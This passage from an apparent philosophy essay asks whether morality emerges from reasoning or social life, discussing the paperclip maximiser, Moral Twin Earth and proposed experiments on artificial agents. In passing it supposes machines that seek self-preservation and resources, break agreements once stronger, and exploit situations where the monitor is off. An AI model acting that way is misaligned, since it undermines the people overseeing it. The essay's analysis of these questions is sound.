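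Some people also argue that anyone who really understood what agony is like would want it to stop, so a maximiser that remained indifferent would have missed an important fact about the world. It might predict everything a tortured man would do without knowing what his pain is like.

A maximiser could understand agony perfectly and keep making paperclips, unless "understand" includes being moved by it. In that case, the maximiser could lack that understanding and still be extremely good at making paperclips. A machine that felt pain would presumably try to avoid it, but it would need some further reason to mind anyone else's. A torturer may know a good deal about what his victim feels and use that knowledge to hurt him more.

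The argument from pain may also lead to an absurd conclusion. Suppose some creature felt overwhelming joy at the sight of paperclips. If fully understanding a feeling always gave us the corresponding aim, we would start valuing paperclips once we fully understood the creature's joy. A defender could reply that we would only have a reason to give the creature some paperclips, which is not absurd. But that reason depends on our already caring about the creature's happiness.

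### A search for goals that everyone shares

In the 2013 LessWrong debate, one participant suggested that a machine might discover better goals by experiment. If it could read its own program, it could look at itself from outside, as we look at a stranger with a silly obsession. It could also copy itself, give each copy a different final goal and watch what the copies did. If copies that wanted to make paperclips, sort pebbles or live like humans all came to share some further goals, this might hint that those goals were objectively worth having.

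Another participant agreed that the copies would share goals but denied that this would reveal a morality. A machine that maximised paperclips and one that maximised ice cream would both try to control the matter of the universe, because matter is useful for making either. Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence and expects it to include self-preservation too. A hundred machines that all seized the same planet would share a goal, but they would not have found a reason to respect its inhabitants.

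The proposer meant goals not directly related to the ones the copies started with, and compared morality to gravity. A machine that learned about gravity would stop trying to climb over every mountain when it could more easily go round, and one that learned about an objective morality might likewise stop acting against it. The critic replied that knowing about gravity helps a machine to make paperclips in a way that knowing they don't matter does not. The critic also doubted that looking from outside would help. We find it silly to devote a life to sorting pebbles because we judge it by human values, and an observer with no values would find no goal sillier than another.

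This is a good answer to the suggestion that shared goals are objectively valuable. But the copies might share more than a desire for matter. They would have no use for rules about how to treat one another if each had a universe to itself, but if they had to live together, they might all benefit from keeping agreements. Armstrong lists cooperation with agents of similar ability among the things useful to almost any agent. The copies would still follow a rule against theft as a means to their goals, but many human rules may have begun the same way. The critic's reply doesn't settle whether machines could come to value such a rule for its own sake. It also doesn't rule out a much stranger result, in which copies with every kind of goal began to protect weak strangers even when this left them worse off.

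### A maximiser among rivals

Suppose a maximiser shares a solar system with one rival, which makes staples. A war would destroy a fraction c of the resources, and the winner would take the rest. If the maximiser wins with probability w, its expected share of the original resources from fighting is w(1 − c). Assume that twice the resources make twice as many paperclips or staples, so each machine tries only to maximise the resources it can expect to get.

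With c = 0.2 and w = 0.5, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to either machine, so both would accept half of the resources in a peaceful settlement. But if w = 0.99, war is worth about 0.79 to the maximiser, so it will refuse an equal split. The table gives other cases with c = 0.2.

| Maximiser's chance of winning | Value of war to maximiser | Value of war to rival | Maximiser's share if both prefer peace |
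|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.56 to 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.79 to 0.99 |

In every row, both machines would do better with some peaceful division than with a war, because a war would waste a fifth of what they are fighting over. But the more powerful machine can demand a larger share. The maximiser accepts half only if its chance of winning is at most 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Even a rival certain to lose could demand something if it could still destroy a fifth of the resources, since the maximiser would rather give up a tenth than lose a fifth. A creature that could neither win nor do damage would get nothing, like the weak creatures Hume imagined. If the maximiser has no peers, so that w is 1 and c is 0, it expects to take everything and has no use for a rule.

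Peace also depends on how each machine rates its chance of winning. If both put their own chance at 70 per cent, each expects 0.56 from a war, and no division can give both that much. A settlement can also break down later. If the maximiser agrees to an equal division when w is 0.5 and then grows until w is 0.7, it can expect to gain by attacking. Armstrong writes that a machine skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once cooperation no longer served its purpose.

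Bostrom's point about trust suggests how the maximiser might come to keep its agreement. The rival might foresee the betrayal and refuse to make peace unless the maximiser rewrote itself to value keeping its word. If the maximiser would get half of the resources with the new goal and an expected 40% without it, it should rewrite itself. It would then have a reason to keep the agreement after it became stronger, even if that meant making fewer paperclips. This is much like Gauthier's argument for being trustworthy, applied to machines that can inspect one another's programs, as Danielson's robots did.

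So an agent that had once needed others might keep its word to them after it no longer needed them. But the maximiser would still have chosen the change for the sake of paperclips, and would look for the one that lost it the fewest paperclips while still being acceptable to its rival. It might promise to respect only this rival's factories, and only for as long as the rival existed. An agent that had always been alone would have had no reason to make even that promise.

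With several machines, the arrangement would look more like a moral practice. They might agree on a standard, recognise breaches of it and punish a machine that robbed another, because each would benefit from preserving the peace. They could also change their behaviour to avoid punishment, which worker bees apparently cannot. But unless they had rewritten their goals, they would follow the rule only to avoid the consequences of breaking it, as a driver slows down for a speed camera. None of them would feel guilty or think that a successful cheat had done wrong. Their arrangement would be closer to a treaty between hostile states than to the joint commitment of Tomasello's hunters.

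### The pebble-sorters and the meaning of "right"

Some people would call the machines' treaty a primitive morality, and others would say it has nothing to do with right and wrong. Yudkowsky's view of moral language supports the second group. His 2008 parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* imagines a species that cares above all about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. Its members make heaps of 23 or 29. A great leader once declared 91 correct, but educated opinion turned against him over the centuries. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, and the war ended after a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

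The pebble-sorters have not worked out that the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles. Cleverer pebble-sorters have generally made better heaps, so most of the species assumes that a superintelligent machine would never make a heap of 8. One commenter pointed out that a machine that could talk to them would easily see that they meant prime numbers, and argued that anyone who built a machine able to communicate with humans would naturally give it a similar morality. The commenter is right that the machine would understand them, but if its goal was to make heaps of 8, it could understand them and keep making heaps of 8.

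*The Meaning of Right* treats the word "right" in much the same way. Yudkowsky takes it to name a fixed standard that we find in human minds. The standard covers survival, happiness, control over one's own life, justice and more than anyone could write out, including the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them. It stays the same when people's desires change. Yudkowsky writes that if someone gave him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing them would still not be right. He does not expect any argument to persuade every possible mind. On this view, a paperclip maximiser could have no false beliefs about what is right and still not try to do it.

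The alternative is to define morality by its function. On this view, a norm is moral if it governs how members of a group treat one another, guides their praise and blame, and gives them a way to settle disputes, even if no human norm has the same content. The machines' treaty could count as a borderline case, since it serves some of these functions but leaves out sincere blame.

### Moral Twin Earth

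A thought experiment by the philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons is useful for testing both views, although they designed it to refute the Cornell realists. Richard Boyd, one of them, had proposed that moral words get their meaning in roughly the way that "water" does. Our word "water" refers to H2O because H2O has shaped our use of the word. In an example by Hilary Putnam, the lakes of a distant planet contain a different liquid, XYZ, which its inhabitants call "water". If we say that water is H2O and they say that it isn't, we do not disagree, because we are talking about different liquids.

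*moral twin earth* (2011) gives a simple version of the moral case. Suppose that on our planet people's praise and blame follow whatever maximises happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth they follow Kant's categorical imperative. According to Boyd's theory, "right" then refers to different properties on the two planets. If we say that it is right to kill one person to save five and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth says that it is wrong, both statements could be true, because they are about different properties.

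Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, use Martians to make the same point and argue that a theory with this result cannot be correct. If humans and Martians met, traded and learned each other's languages, they would translate each other's moral words and argue about what was right. Horgan and Timmons call a theory on which the two groups never really disagree "chauvinistic", because it builds one group's standards into the meaning of moral words. They think the problem also arises among humans. Putnam described a colleague who thought all public spending on welfare was wrong, even if poor children grew up illiterate as a result. If the two would have gone on disagreeing however long they reflected, a theory like Boyd's could imply that they meant different things by "wrong".

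Unlike Boyd's view, Yudkowsky's ties "right" to a standard in our minds, regardless of what has shaped our use of the word. But it has the same consequence if the Martians have a different standard. That consequence seems acceptable for a paperclip maximiser, which would argue about right and wrong only to get more paperclips. It is much harder to accept for Martians who apologise, lie awake over their mistakes and try to convince us that we are wrong. Yudkowsky hopes that most human disagreements would disappear with enough knowledge and reflection, but he offers no such hope for other minds.

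His defenders could question whether disagreement requires a shared meaning. Geirsson argues in *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms* that two people can have a real moral disagreement even if their words refer to different things. We and the Martians cannot both get our way about whether to kill the one person, so we still have something to argue about. Other philosophers suggest that the dispute is about how to use the word "right", or that ordinary people are poor judges of whether they disagree with speakers of an imaginary language.

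Sinhababu, in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, avoids these replies by leaving out the second speaker. In one case, an astronaut wakes up in an alien hospital after a crash that may have scrambled his moral judgement. He feels sure it is wrong to push an innocent man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. The nurse tells him that he comes from a planet where aggregate happiness has shaped the use of moral words, so everyone at home would push the man. If he had learned something similar about "water", he would change his mind about what water is, but it does not seem that he should change his mind about pushing the man.

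This is a strong objection to Boyd but only a partial one to Yudkowsky, who does not tell the astronaut to follow his linguistic community. Yudkowsky's own example of the pill is a bigger problem for him. Before taking the pill, a man can truly say that killing would still be wrong. After taking it, he might say that killing is right, and if "right" names whatever standard the speaker now has, that would also be true, and he would not be disagreeing with his earlier self. Yudkowsky could say that the pill changes only the man's desires and not his standard, but a stronger pill would presumably change both.

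The functional view handles the Martian case better, because their word "right" has the same function as ours, so we can translate it and argue with them. But that function does not determine who is correct. Horgan and Timmons point out that the truisms everyone accepts, such as that we ought not to do what is wrong all things considered, are too general to identify one property as rightness. Describing the function in more detail creates a different problem. Sinhababu imagines a society in which moral words persist because they keep women, the poor and other races subordinate. If "wrong" meant whatever the word had to condemn to serve that purpose, resisting oppression would be wrong.

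The functional view is therefore more convincing as an account of moral practice than of moral facts. It explains why the Martians have a morality, and why machines that never sincerely blame anyone or accept a protest have at most part of one. It does not imply that the Martians' norms, the machines' or our own are correct. Yudkowsky's view does imply that some acts are really wrong, but only because it makes a human standard part of what "wrong" means.

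### Whether reflection would bring minds together

What some call the convergent morality thesis is weaker than the thesis from reasoning. Its defenders think that a substantial fraction of possible minds would come to want roughly the same things if they reflected enough, and that these are roughly the things we would end up thinking good. The thesis allows that some paperclip maximisers would never come to want these things, however much they reflected, and it does not require moral realism.

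The best evidence that reflection leads minds toward moral agreement comes from humans. People who change their moral views after careful thought often regard the change as progress, and many of us would give some weight to the opinion of a wise person from a distant culture who had thought about a question for longer than we had. If reflection brings humans closer to moral agreement, it might do the same for other minds, especially those that also evolved in groups. A society that valued only paperclips and one that valued only staples would probably both prohibit theft, since theft would slow production.

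The paperclip and staple societies also illustrate a weakness of the claim. Both would derive the prohibition from the needs of any productive society, but neither could derive its goal of making paperclips or staples that way. If human morality has a similar core that comes from our particular history, alien minds might agree with us about theft and promises but disagree about what makes life worth living.

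Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives several reasons for doubting that even humans will converge on the same moral views. People now agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement could disappear once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly, because some may want pure pleasure and others the satisfaction of preferences. People have also reflected very little so far, and views that are similar now may diverge with more reflection, just as two walkers who set off in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

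The paper also argues that moral realism would not make convergence likely. The true morality might be so strange that people resisted learning it, and those who did learn it might have little motivation to follow it. If realism is false, ethics has many details that reflection may not settle. Two people could agree that only pleasure matters and still differ about which kind of experience is best. Present human agreement is therefore weak evidence about what paperclip makers or Martians would come to think, though none of this proves that minds would diverge.

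MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in compromise. Environmentalists could keep the Earth wild while people who wanted to spread happiness as widely as possible settled distant galaxies. Each side would get most of what it wanted without changing its values. But such bargains are harder between agents who always want more resources, and a paperclip maximiser is an extreme example of such an agent. It also has no objection to threats, so in the conflict over the solar system, a machine could improve its terms by building weapons useful only for destroying what its rival wanted.

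### Unbidden morality and morality by design

A machine can also be moral because its makers wanted it to be. If programmers give a machine the final goal of treating people well and it does so, its good conduct is no evidence that intelligence leads to morality. The orthogonality thesis allows for such machines as easily as for paperclip maximisers. Armstrong thinks the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that they cannot rely on intelligence to supply good goals and must instil them carefully.

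Modern training methods blur the line between emergence and design. Suppose nobody writes a rule against cruelty, but a machine learns from millions of human conversations, and its trainers reward the answers they find kind. Some details of its kindness may surprise them. But both the conversations and the rewards reflected human morality, so the machine could have inherited its norms from people, much as a child does from its parents.

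The machines that made peace with one another are a clearer case of emergence if nobody gave them moral rules to learn from. A machine that rewrote itself to value promises would have designed part of its own morality, but because of its situation rather than because its makers approved of honesty. Such machines might be much less pleasant than one that people had trained to be kind, but they would be better evidence that morality emerges from social life.

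Philosophers gave the paperclip maximiser its goal, then asked whether reasoning would change that goal. If the maximiser would keep it, that counts against the claim that reasoning leads every mind to morality. But we can't infer from this which goals machines would develop if nobody chose their goals for them.

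## What a test of the claim would require

Observing machines whose goals nobody chose might not be enough to establish whether they had become moral. An experimenter could build such machines, leave them alone and learn everything about how they treated one another, but might still not know whether any of that conduct was right or wrong.

### Protons and burning cats

Gilbert Harman, who told the story of Albert and his cat, set out this problem in *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977). He starts with the principle that one death is better than five, which looks testable. The principle rightly tells a doctor who can save either one badly injured patient or five others to save the five. But it would also tell a doctor to cut up a healthy patient who has come in for routine tests and give his organs to five people who need transplants. This seems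 plainly wrong, so the example counts against the principle. Harman points out, however, that we have only compared the principle with our feelings about imagined cases. Physicists do thought experiments too, but they can also test a hypothesis in the world.

If you turn a corner and see some children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, you can see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Harman accepts that this is an observation even though it depends on your moral beliefs, because all observation depends on beliefs of some kind. For example, a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "There goes a proton" relies on a good deal of theory.

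The two thoughts differ in what explains them. To explain the physicist's thought, we have to suppose that a proton caused the trail he saw. If his training explained the thought just as well without a proton, the thought would not be evidence of one. To explain your thought, we need the children, the cat, the fire and your moral outlook. Whether burning cats is in fact wrong seems to make no difference to the explanation.

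Harman considers whether the children might have burned the cat because it was wrong, in which case the wrongness would help explain what you saw. He answers that their belief that it was wrong would be enough to explain it. He also doubts that ethics can be defended by comparing it with mathematics. Nobody can see the number twelve, but physicists need arithmetic to explain what they see, and they never seem to need a moral principle. He thinks this is a reason to take seriously the view that there are no moral facts, but not a proof of it.

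Nicholas Sturgeon, one of the Cornell realists, replied with a test, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out. If a fact is irrelevant to explaining something, that thing would have happened without it. The test is therefore whether you would still have thought the children were doing wrong if their act had been innocent. For it to be innocent, it would have to differ in some natural respect too. Zhong (2010), in *A Non-Reductive Naturalist Approach to Moral Explanation*, suggests imagining that they were burning an old toy cat. You would probably not have condemned that, so the wrongness made a difference to what you thought. Sturgeon allows that wrongness sometimes makes no difference. For example, a man who hates to see children enjoying themselves would condemn them whatever they were burning.

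Harman's supporters can instead ask whether you would still have thought the act wrong if the children had burned the cat exactly as they did but doing so had not been wrong. Presumably you would. Sturgeon agrees, but says the same is true in physics. If the physicist's theory were badly mistaken and such trails had nothing to do with protons, he would still have looked at the trail and thought of a proton. Zhong doubts that the question about the cat makes sense, because if burning a cat for fun is wrong, it is wrong in every possible world.

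Sturgeon's test does not reliably show what explains what. In an example by Judith Thomson, Donald shouts "Boo!" in the middle of someone's speech. If his behaviour had not been rude, the tape recording would have no shout on it, but the shout made that sound, not its rudeness. Zhong describes the opposite case. A city installs a projector that will show an image of a tree in the square as soon as anybody steals the real one. A visitor who sees the real tree believes there is a tree in the square. She would have believed this without the real tree, but the tree still explains her belief.

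I think Sturgeon is right that someone who already accepts some moral claims can treat people's reactions as evidence for others. But if a colleague doubts that a proton left the trail, a physicist can also put the chamber in a magnetic field and measure how the path bends, since a different particle would bend differently. Suppose two people agree about every natural fact, but one thinks that cruelty is really wrong and the other thinks only that humans evolved to hate it. They will expect the same reactions from the same witnesses, so it is hard to see what they could measure to settle their disagreement.

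Zhong thinks moral properties can be useful to science because they unify different cases that have similar effects. For example, many different political and economic arrangements are unjust, and they tend to have similar results, such as unrest and revolution. But to test this, a researcher would first have to list the unjust arrangements. A sceptic could give the same list the heading "arrangements that people like us call unjust", and it would predict revolutions just as well.

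Researchers can therefore study cooperative behaviour by observation. They can also study moral practice this way, but it is harder because they have to infer expectations and judgements from what creatures do. They cannot establish moral facts by observation without a philosophical premise. If wrongness is the same thing as causing needless suffering, then measuring needless suffering measures wrongness. If whatever all good reasoners would agree on is right, then agreement among aliens would be evidence about what is right. But the observations would not support either premise, and a person who rejected both could accept every result. Philosophers who think we know moral truths by reason alone, as we know mathematics, would not expect experiments to help establish them.

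### Four things to settle beforehand

A claim about moral practice can be tested if its defenders commit themselves before they see the results. They have to settle four things:

- the class of systems that the claim covers
- the mark by which an observer will recognise morality
- the condition that is supposed to produce it
- the result that would show the claim to be false.

The class of systems the claim covers must be defined without moral terms, as "sapient system" is. The thesis that morality emerges from reasoning also needs a measure of how well a system reasons, such as its success at unfamiliar proofs, forecasts and plans. Otherwise, defenders of the thesis can always say that a machine that did not become moral had not reasoned well enough.

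Researchers must be able to add or remove the condition being tested. Even if a hundred populations of mutually dependent agents all develop norms, dependence may not be the cause, since agents who did not need one another might have developed the same norms. To find out, researchers would have to compare populations with and without mutual dependence.

The thesis that morality emerges from social life could be tested on 200 populations of agents that learn from experience, can recognise one another and cannot overpower one another. In half of the populations, an agent can get food only with a partner, while in the other half each agent can feed itself. A testable version of the thesis might be that, after an agreed number of rounds, at least 80 of the 100 populations that need partners will contain agents that regularly punish, at a loss to themselves, those who rob a third party, and no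 more than 20 of the other populations will. If the numbers are 45 and 40, this version is false. Its defenders may then propose another, with a longer trial or cleverer agents, but they have to test it on new populations.

The figures of 80 and 20 are arbitrary. A defender who thinks dependence only makes morality more likely could choose lower ones, but Darwin's word was "inevitably", which would require a figure close to 100.

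### Telling morality from prudence

Agents acting out of prudence can behave as moral ones would, so the most important choice in a test is which behavior to count as evidence of morality. Researchers could look for third-party enforcement, compliance when nobody is watching, or concern for those who cannot retaliate.

Third-party enforcement distinguishes a norm from private revenge. The chimpanzees did not show it, because they punished thieves only for stealing their own food. But third-party enforcement may come from prudence rather than morality. The paperclip and staple machines would punish a robber to protect a peace that suits them all, and a person may join in punishing a cheat so that others will think her a good partner. Punishment is better evidence of morality when the punishers stay anonymous, gain nothing and will never meet the offender again.

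Compliance when unobserved is more useful because researchers can vary the chance of detection. Suppose an agent gains 10 points by breaking a rule but loses 40 if others find out. A prudent agent will keep the rule if the chance of detection is above one in four (10/40). If researchers double the gain, that threshold rises to one in two. Its compliance should therefore change with the chance of detection. An agent that cares about the rule itself may also break it for a large enough gain, but it should not start breaking it merely because detection has become less likely.

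An agent may keep a rule in private from habit, as drivers stop at red lights on empty roads, or because it suspects that somebody is watching. Researchers should therefore check that the agent exploits privacy in other matters. A machine that takes forbidden shortcuts whenever it thinks the monitor is off, yet never robs its neighbour, has shown that it distinguishes between monitored and private situations.

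Using a victim who cannot retaliate removes another prudent motive for kindness, but others may remain, such as winning the admiration of onlookers or avoiding trouble with the victim's strong friends. Affection can also produce the same behavior as principle. A bird feeds her chicks even though they could never punish her for stopping, and nobody supposes that she is following a norm.

The best single test gives an agent the chance to take something valuable from a helpless stranger, with no witnesses and no future dealings. If the agent keeps declining as the prize grows, prudence is a poor explanation. To rule out affection or a fixed aversion, researchers could then check whether it applies the same standard elsewhere, by objecting when another agent robs a stranger and by giving something back when someone points out that it has taken too much.

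A group could fail this test and still have a morality. Slaveholders who keep faith with one another have a moral practice, yet they would consistently fail. Concern for the weak belongs to the content of some moral codes, so it can be strong evidence of something beyond prudence without being part of the definition of morality. A group without third-party enforcement would hardly have norms at all, but such enforcement is weaker evidence of something beyond prudence, because a group can have plenty of it for entirely prudent reasons.

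### What each thesis predicts

The table compares the three theses in four cases. In the unequal case, some agents are strong enough to impose their will on the others and do not need them.

| Case | Thesis from goals | Thesis from reasoning | Thesis from social life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone reasoner | Moral facts apply to it; no prediction about conduct | It accepts basic moral claims and acts on them when it can | No moral practice |
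| Social agents of equal power | The same | All accept the same basic claims, whatever goals they began with | A moral practice, with its content left open |
| Social agents of unequal power | The same | The strong act on the same moral claims towards the weak as towards one another | A practice among the strong if they need one another; no prediction that it covers the weak |
| Colony without conflicts of interest | The same | The same moral claims if its members can reason; otherwise no prediction | Cooperation, but doubtful whether there is a moral practice |

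In the column for the thesis that morality emerges from goals, every row has the same entry, and that entry includes nothing an observer could see. No experiment can therefore test the thesis without a further premise about moral facts.

Studying agents of equal power does little to show whether morality comes from reasoning or from social life, because we would expect rules against theft and lying under either thesis. Most people who want to see morality emerge would probably still begin with this case, which is the easiest to set up. To distinguish the two theses in it, researchers would have to give different populations very different final goals and see whether the same moral claims appeared in all of them.

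A lone reasoner would separate the theses much better, but it is awkward to study because a machine has no chance to behave well when there is nobody it could wrong. The experimenters could let it reason in isolation for a long time, then show it a helpless stranger whose parts it could use. The encounter would have to be brief and the stranger useless as an ally, so that the two did not form a society. If machines with many different goals spared the stranger, and better reasoners did so more often, that would be strong evidence that morality emerges from reasoning. If the machines reasoned very well but still took the stranger apart, defenders of that thesis should abandon it, or at least limit it from "any sapient system" to a smaller class that they can describe.

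A similar test, with less artificial agents, would use populations in which some members have more power than others. If the strong protect the weak even when doing so leaves them worse off and no one is watching, mutual need cannot fully explain their conduct. That result would not refute the thesis from social life, which is only that a moral practice arises under certain conditions, not that it arises nowhere else. If the strong exclude the weak in nearly every population, as both Gauthier and Hume would have expected, the thesis from reasoning would be hard to defend.

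The colony exposes a gap in the thesis from social life. Its members need one another, and we can suppose that they are sapient and that none can dominate the rest. Read literally, the thesis predicts that they will have a moral practice. But the usual explanation of moral practices is that they control conflicts, and this colony has none. Perhaps its members would simply cooperate. Or they might still develop norms about carelessness, just as engineers who all want a bridge to stay up will reproach a colleague who skips an inspection. A defender of the thesis could predict either outcome, but has to do so before looking at the colony.

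### Testing whether the morality is emergent

Even if a group develops a moral practice, calling it "emergent" adds something only if the practice depends on how the members interact. Yudkowsky's deletion test shows whether the word adds anything to a sentence, but experiments are needed to find out whether the sentence is true.

Suppose a group has a norm against taking food from another member's store. The researchers should first find out how the members behaved before they met. If each already refused to rob strangers, the group has merely brought together honest individuals. Next, the researchers could keep the same members and change who deals with whom, as Alexander and Skyrms did in their cake-division study, or change who can see what. They could also replace the members one by one, without changing the pattern of dealings, to see whether the norm survives, as a school's customs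 can outlast its pupils.

Under Bedau's definition, a weakly emergent property can be predicted only by simulation, which suggests another check. If the average generosity of a group's members predicts its norms as accurately as a full simulation of their interactions, the norms are not emergent in his sense. None of these experiments can test for strong emergence, because a failure to deduce a norm from facts about the members doesn't show that the deduction is impossible.

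Some researchers would prefer to measure emergence with a number. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues proposed effective information, which measures how much, on average, knowing a system's present state would narrow down its next one if the system were put in each of its states equally often. Hoel calls it causal emergence when a coarse description of a system has more effective information than a detailed one.

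Consider a machine with four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C it moves at random to A, B or C, each with a probability of one third. From D it always stays in D. If we start it in each state equally often, all four states are equally likely to come next. Learning that it started in D narrows four possibilities to one, which is worth log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits. Learning that it started in A, B or C narrows four possibilities to three, which is worth log<sub>2</sub>(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The average is

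(3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 ≈ 0.81 bits.

A coarser description of the machine treats A, B and C as a single state called "mixing". The machine then has two states and always stays in the one it is in. If we start it in each state equally often, learning the starting state narrows the possible next states from two to one, which is 1 bit of information. The coarser description has more effective information, even though it leaves out detail.

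Critics object to the change in weights. In the detailed calculation the machine starts in D a quarter of the time, but in the summary it starts there half the time. If we keep the original weights, the summary also comes to 0.81 bits. If we start the detailed machine in D half the time and in each of the other states a sixth of the time, the detailed calculation comes to 1 bit. So the whole gain in this example comes from the choice of starting points. Hoel could answer that treating each description's states equally is natural, since someone testing a light switch tries "on" as often as "off" and does not count the arrangements of atoms in each. That is a reasonable policy for an experimenter, but it does not show that the coarse description includes causes that are absent from the detailed one. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst has questioned whether the measure captures anything causal or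 emergent.

Nobody seems to have applied effective information to moral norms. Doing so would be laborious, because the calculation requires the probability of moving from each state of the group to every other state, and a group of only 20 agents with two options each has more than a million states. A simplified model might be manageable. But a high score would show at most that "the norm is in force" is a good summary for predicting what the group does next.

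### Independent origins

Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved powered flight separately, which is good evidence that animals tend to evolve it. The thousand or more living bat species add very little to that evidence, because they inherited their wings from a common ancestor.

All human societies have some kind of moral practice, but they may not be independent cases. They inherited the same kind of brain, and they have traded with, conquered and converted one another for thousands of years. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in about 350 societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of them were independent. If two neighbouring peoples had copied a custom from a third, Tylor would have counted one invention three times.

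How independent the cases in a test need to be depends on the claim being tested. Comparing two human societies that had been out of contact for a very long time could provide evidence about moral codes. If both came to condemn theft, that would suggest that living together may lead creatures like us to that rule. But both societies inherited their moral capacity from the same ancestors, so the comparison could not show whether creatures unlike us would have one at all. Testing that would require minds with a separate history, such as another species, aliens or machines.

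Machines are the only agents we can build to order, but most of those that can discuss ethics learned to do it from people. A language model's training data includes sermons, court reports and advice columns. If the model refuses to rob a stranger, it may have worked out that it ought not to, or it may be doing what people in its training data approve of. A thousand copies of the model would not provide a thousand independent pieces of evidence, and models from rival companies are hardly independent either, because they were trained on much the same text.

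Removing sermons from the training text would not be enough to keep out human morality, because novels and even complaints about late deliveries are full of promises, fairness and blame. Even in a simulated world with no human language, the designers may accidentally supply part of a norm. For example, if they give agents a "punish" action that harms only those who have just taken food, the agents have to learn when to use it, but the designers have already decided that taking food is an offence.

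Researchers can reduce these problems by training agents from scratch in a world where they can move, carry, push and signal, and seeing whether they come to use pushing as punishment. They can also vary the payoffs so that a familiar human rule would do harm, and check whether the agents adopt it anyway. An unfamiliar norm that suited the agents' own situation would be stronger evidence that the norm had emerged rather than been copied. However, the machines that reason best have generally learned from people, and agents trained without human examples have been much simpler. This is a serious problem for testing the thesis from reasoning, which requires highly capable agents, but a minor one for the thesis from social life, which can be tested with simpler ones.

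### The proposal to build free agents

One proposal is to build "free agents", machines that can revise their own values by thinking, and see whether they become moral. They are free in what they think, so they could still be limited to answering yes or no.

A free agent would learn a model of the world and give each state of it a value, which would guide its actions. Its designer would choose the starting values. The agent would also have a private workspace where it could copy, compare and combine pieces of information. At first it would not know what these mental steps were good for, but it would learn to use them because planning gets better results, as an infant learns to use its hands. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, it could also change its values through reasoning, as a person who loses his faith may stop valuing prayer.

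The hope is that such a machine would develop the way a thoughtful human does. A child is first moved by pleasure and pain, and learns to reason because reasoning is useful. Later she notices that she could have acted differently, and wonders which goals are worth having. The author expects that most agents that ask this question for long enough will put a high value on reducing suffering.

An agent whose values are open to revision is a better subject for a test than the paperclip maximiser, because nobody can predict the agent's conduct from its description, as we can with the maximiser.

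The proposal is not yet fully specified, though, and it builds in some of what a test should find out. One version gives the agent "beliefs about value", which by definition change what it pursues. If the agent then acted on its moral conclusions, that would not show whether moral conclusions move agents that lack this mechanism. The proposal also lists empathy as an ingredient that might help. Building in empathy would give the agent much of what Darwin included in the social instincts, so its kindness would be weak evidence for the power of reasoning.

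The claim behind the proposal is also hard to refute. The claim is that for any conscious agent, there is some knowledge that would make it act morally. If an agent has read everything in the library and is still cruel, a defender can say that the knowledge it needed was not there. To make the claim testable, its defenders would have to specify the knowledge and the time allowed for thinking about it, and agree that an agent that had both and was still cruel would refute the claim.

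A test must also keep human ideas about morality from contaminating the result. The author suggests teaching the agent ethics from books and prompting it to ask what matters. Another suggestion is to ask a language model what training objective would make a more moral model, train a new model on the answer and perhaps repeat the process. The author wants to build a good machine, so human help is welcome. But a model given a question containing the word "moral" can draw on what people have written about morality, and the experiment then measures how well the model has understood that writing.

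The author also remarks that a free agent built 500 years ago would have told people that witch-hunts were a terrible idea, which suggests a test. Researchers could train a model only on writings from a society that believed in witch-hunts and see whether it came to condemn them. They would have to leave out early critics such as the physician Johann Weyer, who attacked the persecutions in 1563. Even a clear success would show only that reasoning can improve a morality that an agent already has. People at the time also believed in mercy and in not punishing the innocent, and those beliefs may have been enough to lead someone to condemn the trials once they saw that the accused had done nothing.

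A cleaner experiment would begin with many free agents raised without human texts. Some would start out valuing paperclips, some their own survival and some the suffering of others. Half of each group would be able to revise their values and half would not. After an agreed period of reasoning, each would meet a helpless stranger in private. The measure would have to be an act that required the agents to give up what they originally wanted. A goal that is useful for almost anything would not work as a measure, because agents with any values might come to share it, as the critic in the LessWrong exchange pointed out. If the agents that could revise their values mostly spared the stranger, whatever they had first wanted, the thesis from reasoning would have passed a hard test. If each agent's starting values still predicted its conduct, the thesis would have failed, at least for agents of that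 kind.

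## What experiments on societies and artificial agents have found

Nobody seems to have run that experiment. Researchers have instead searched descriptions of human societies for shared moral rules, trained simple agents in simulated worlds, and put language models into groups to see what they settle on. Nearly all of this work bears on the thesis that morality emerges from social life, and it provides very little evidence about whether a lone reasoner would become moral.

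### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

If moral practices arise because people need one another, people everywhere should approve of conduct that helps them live together. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested a detailed version of this idea in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* They hold that morality is a collection of solutions, some inherited and some invented, to recurring problems of cooperation. They used game theory to derive seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting other people's property. Bravery and deference are included because they let rivals settle a conflict by display and submission instead of a fight. The theory predicts that every society will regard all seven as morally good.

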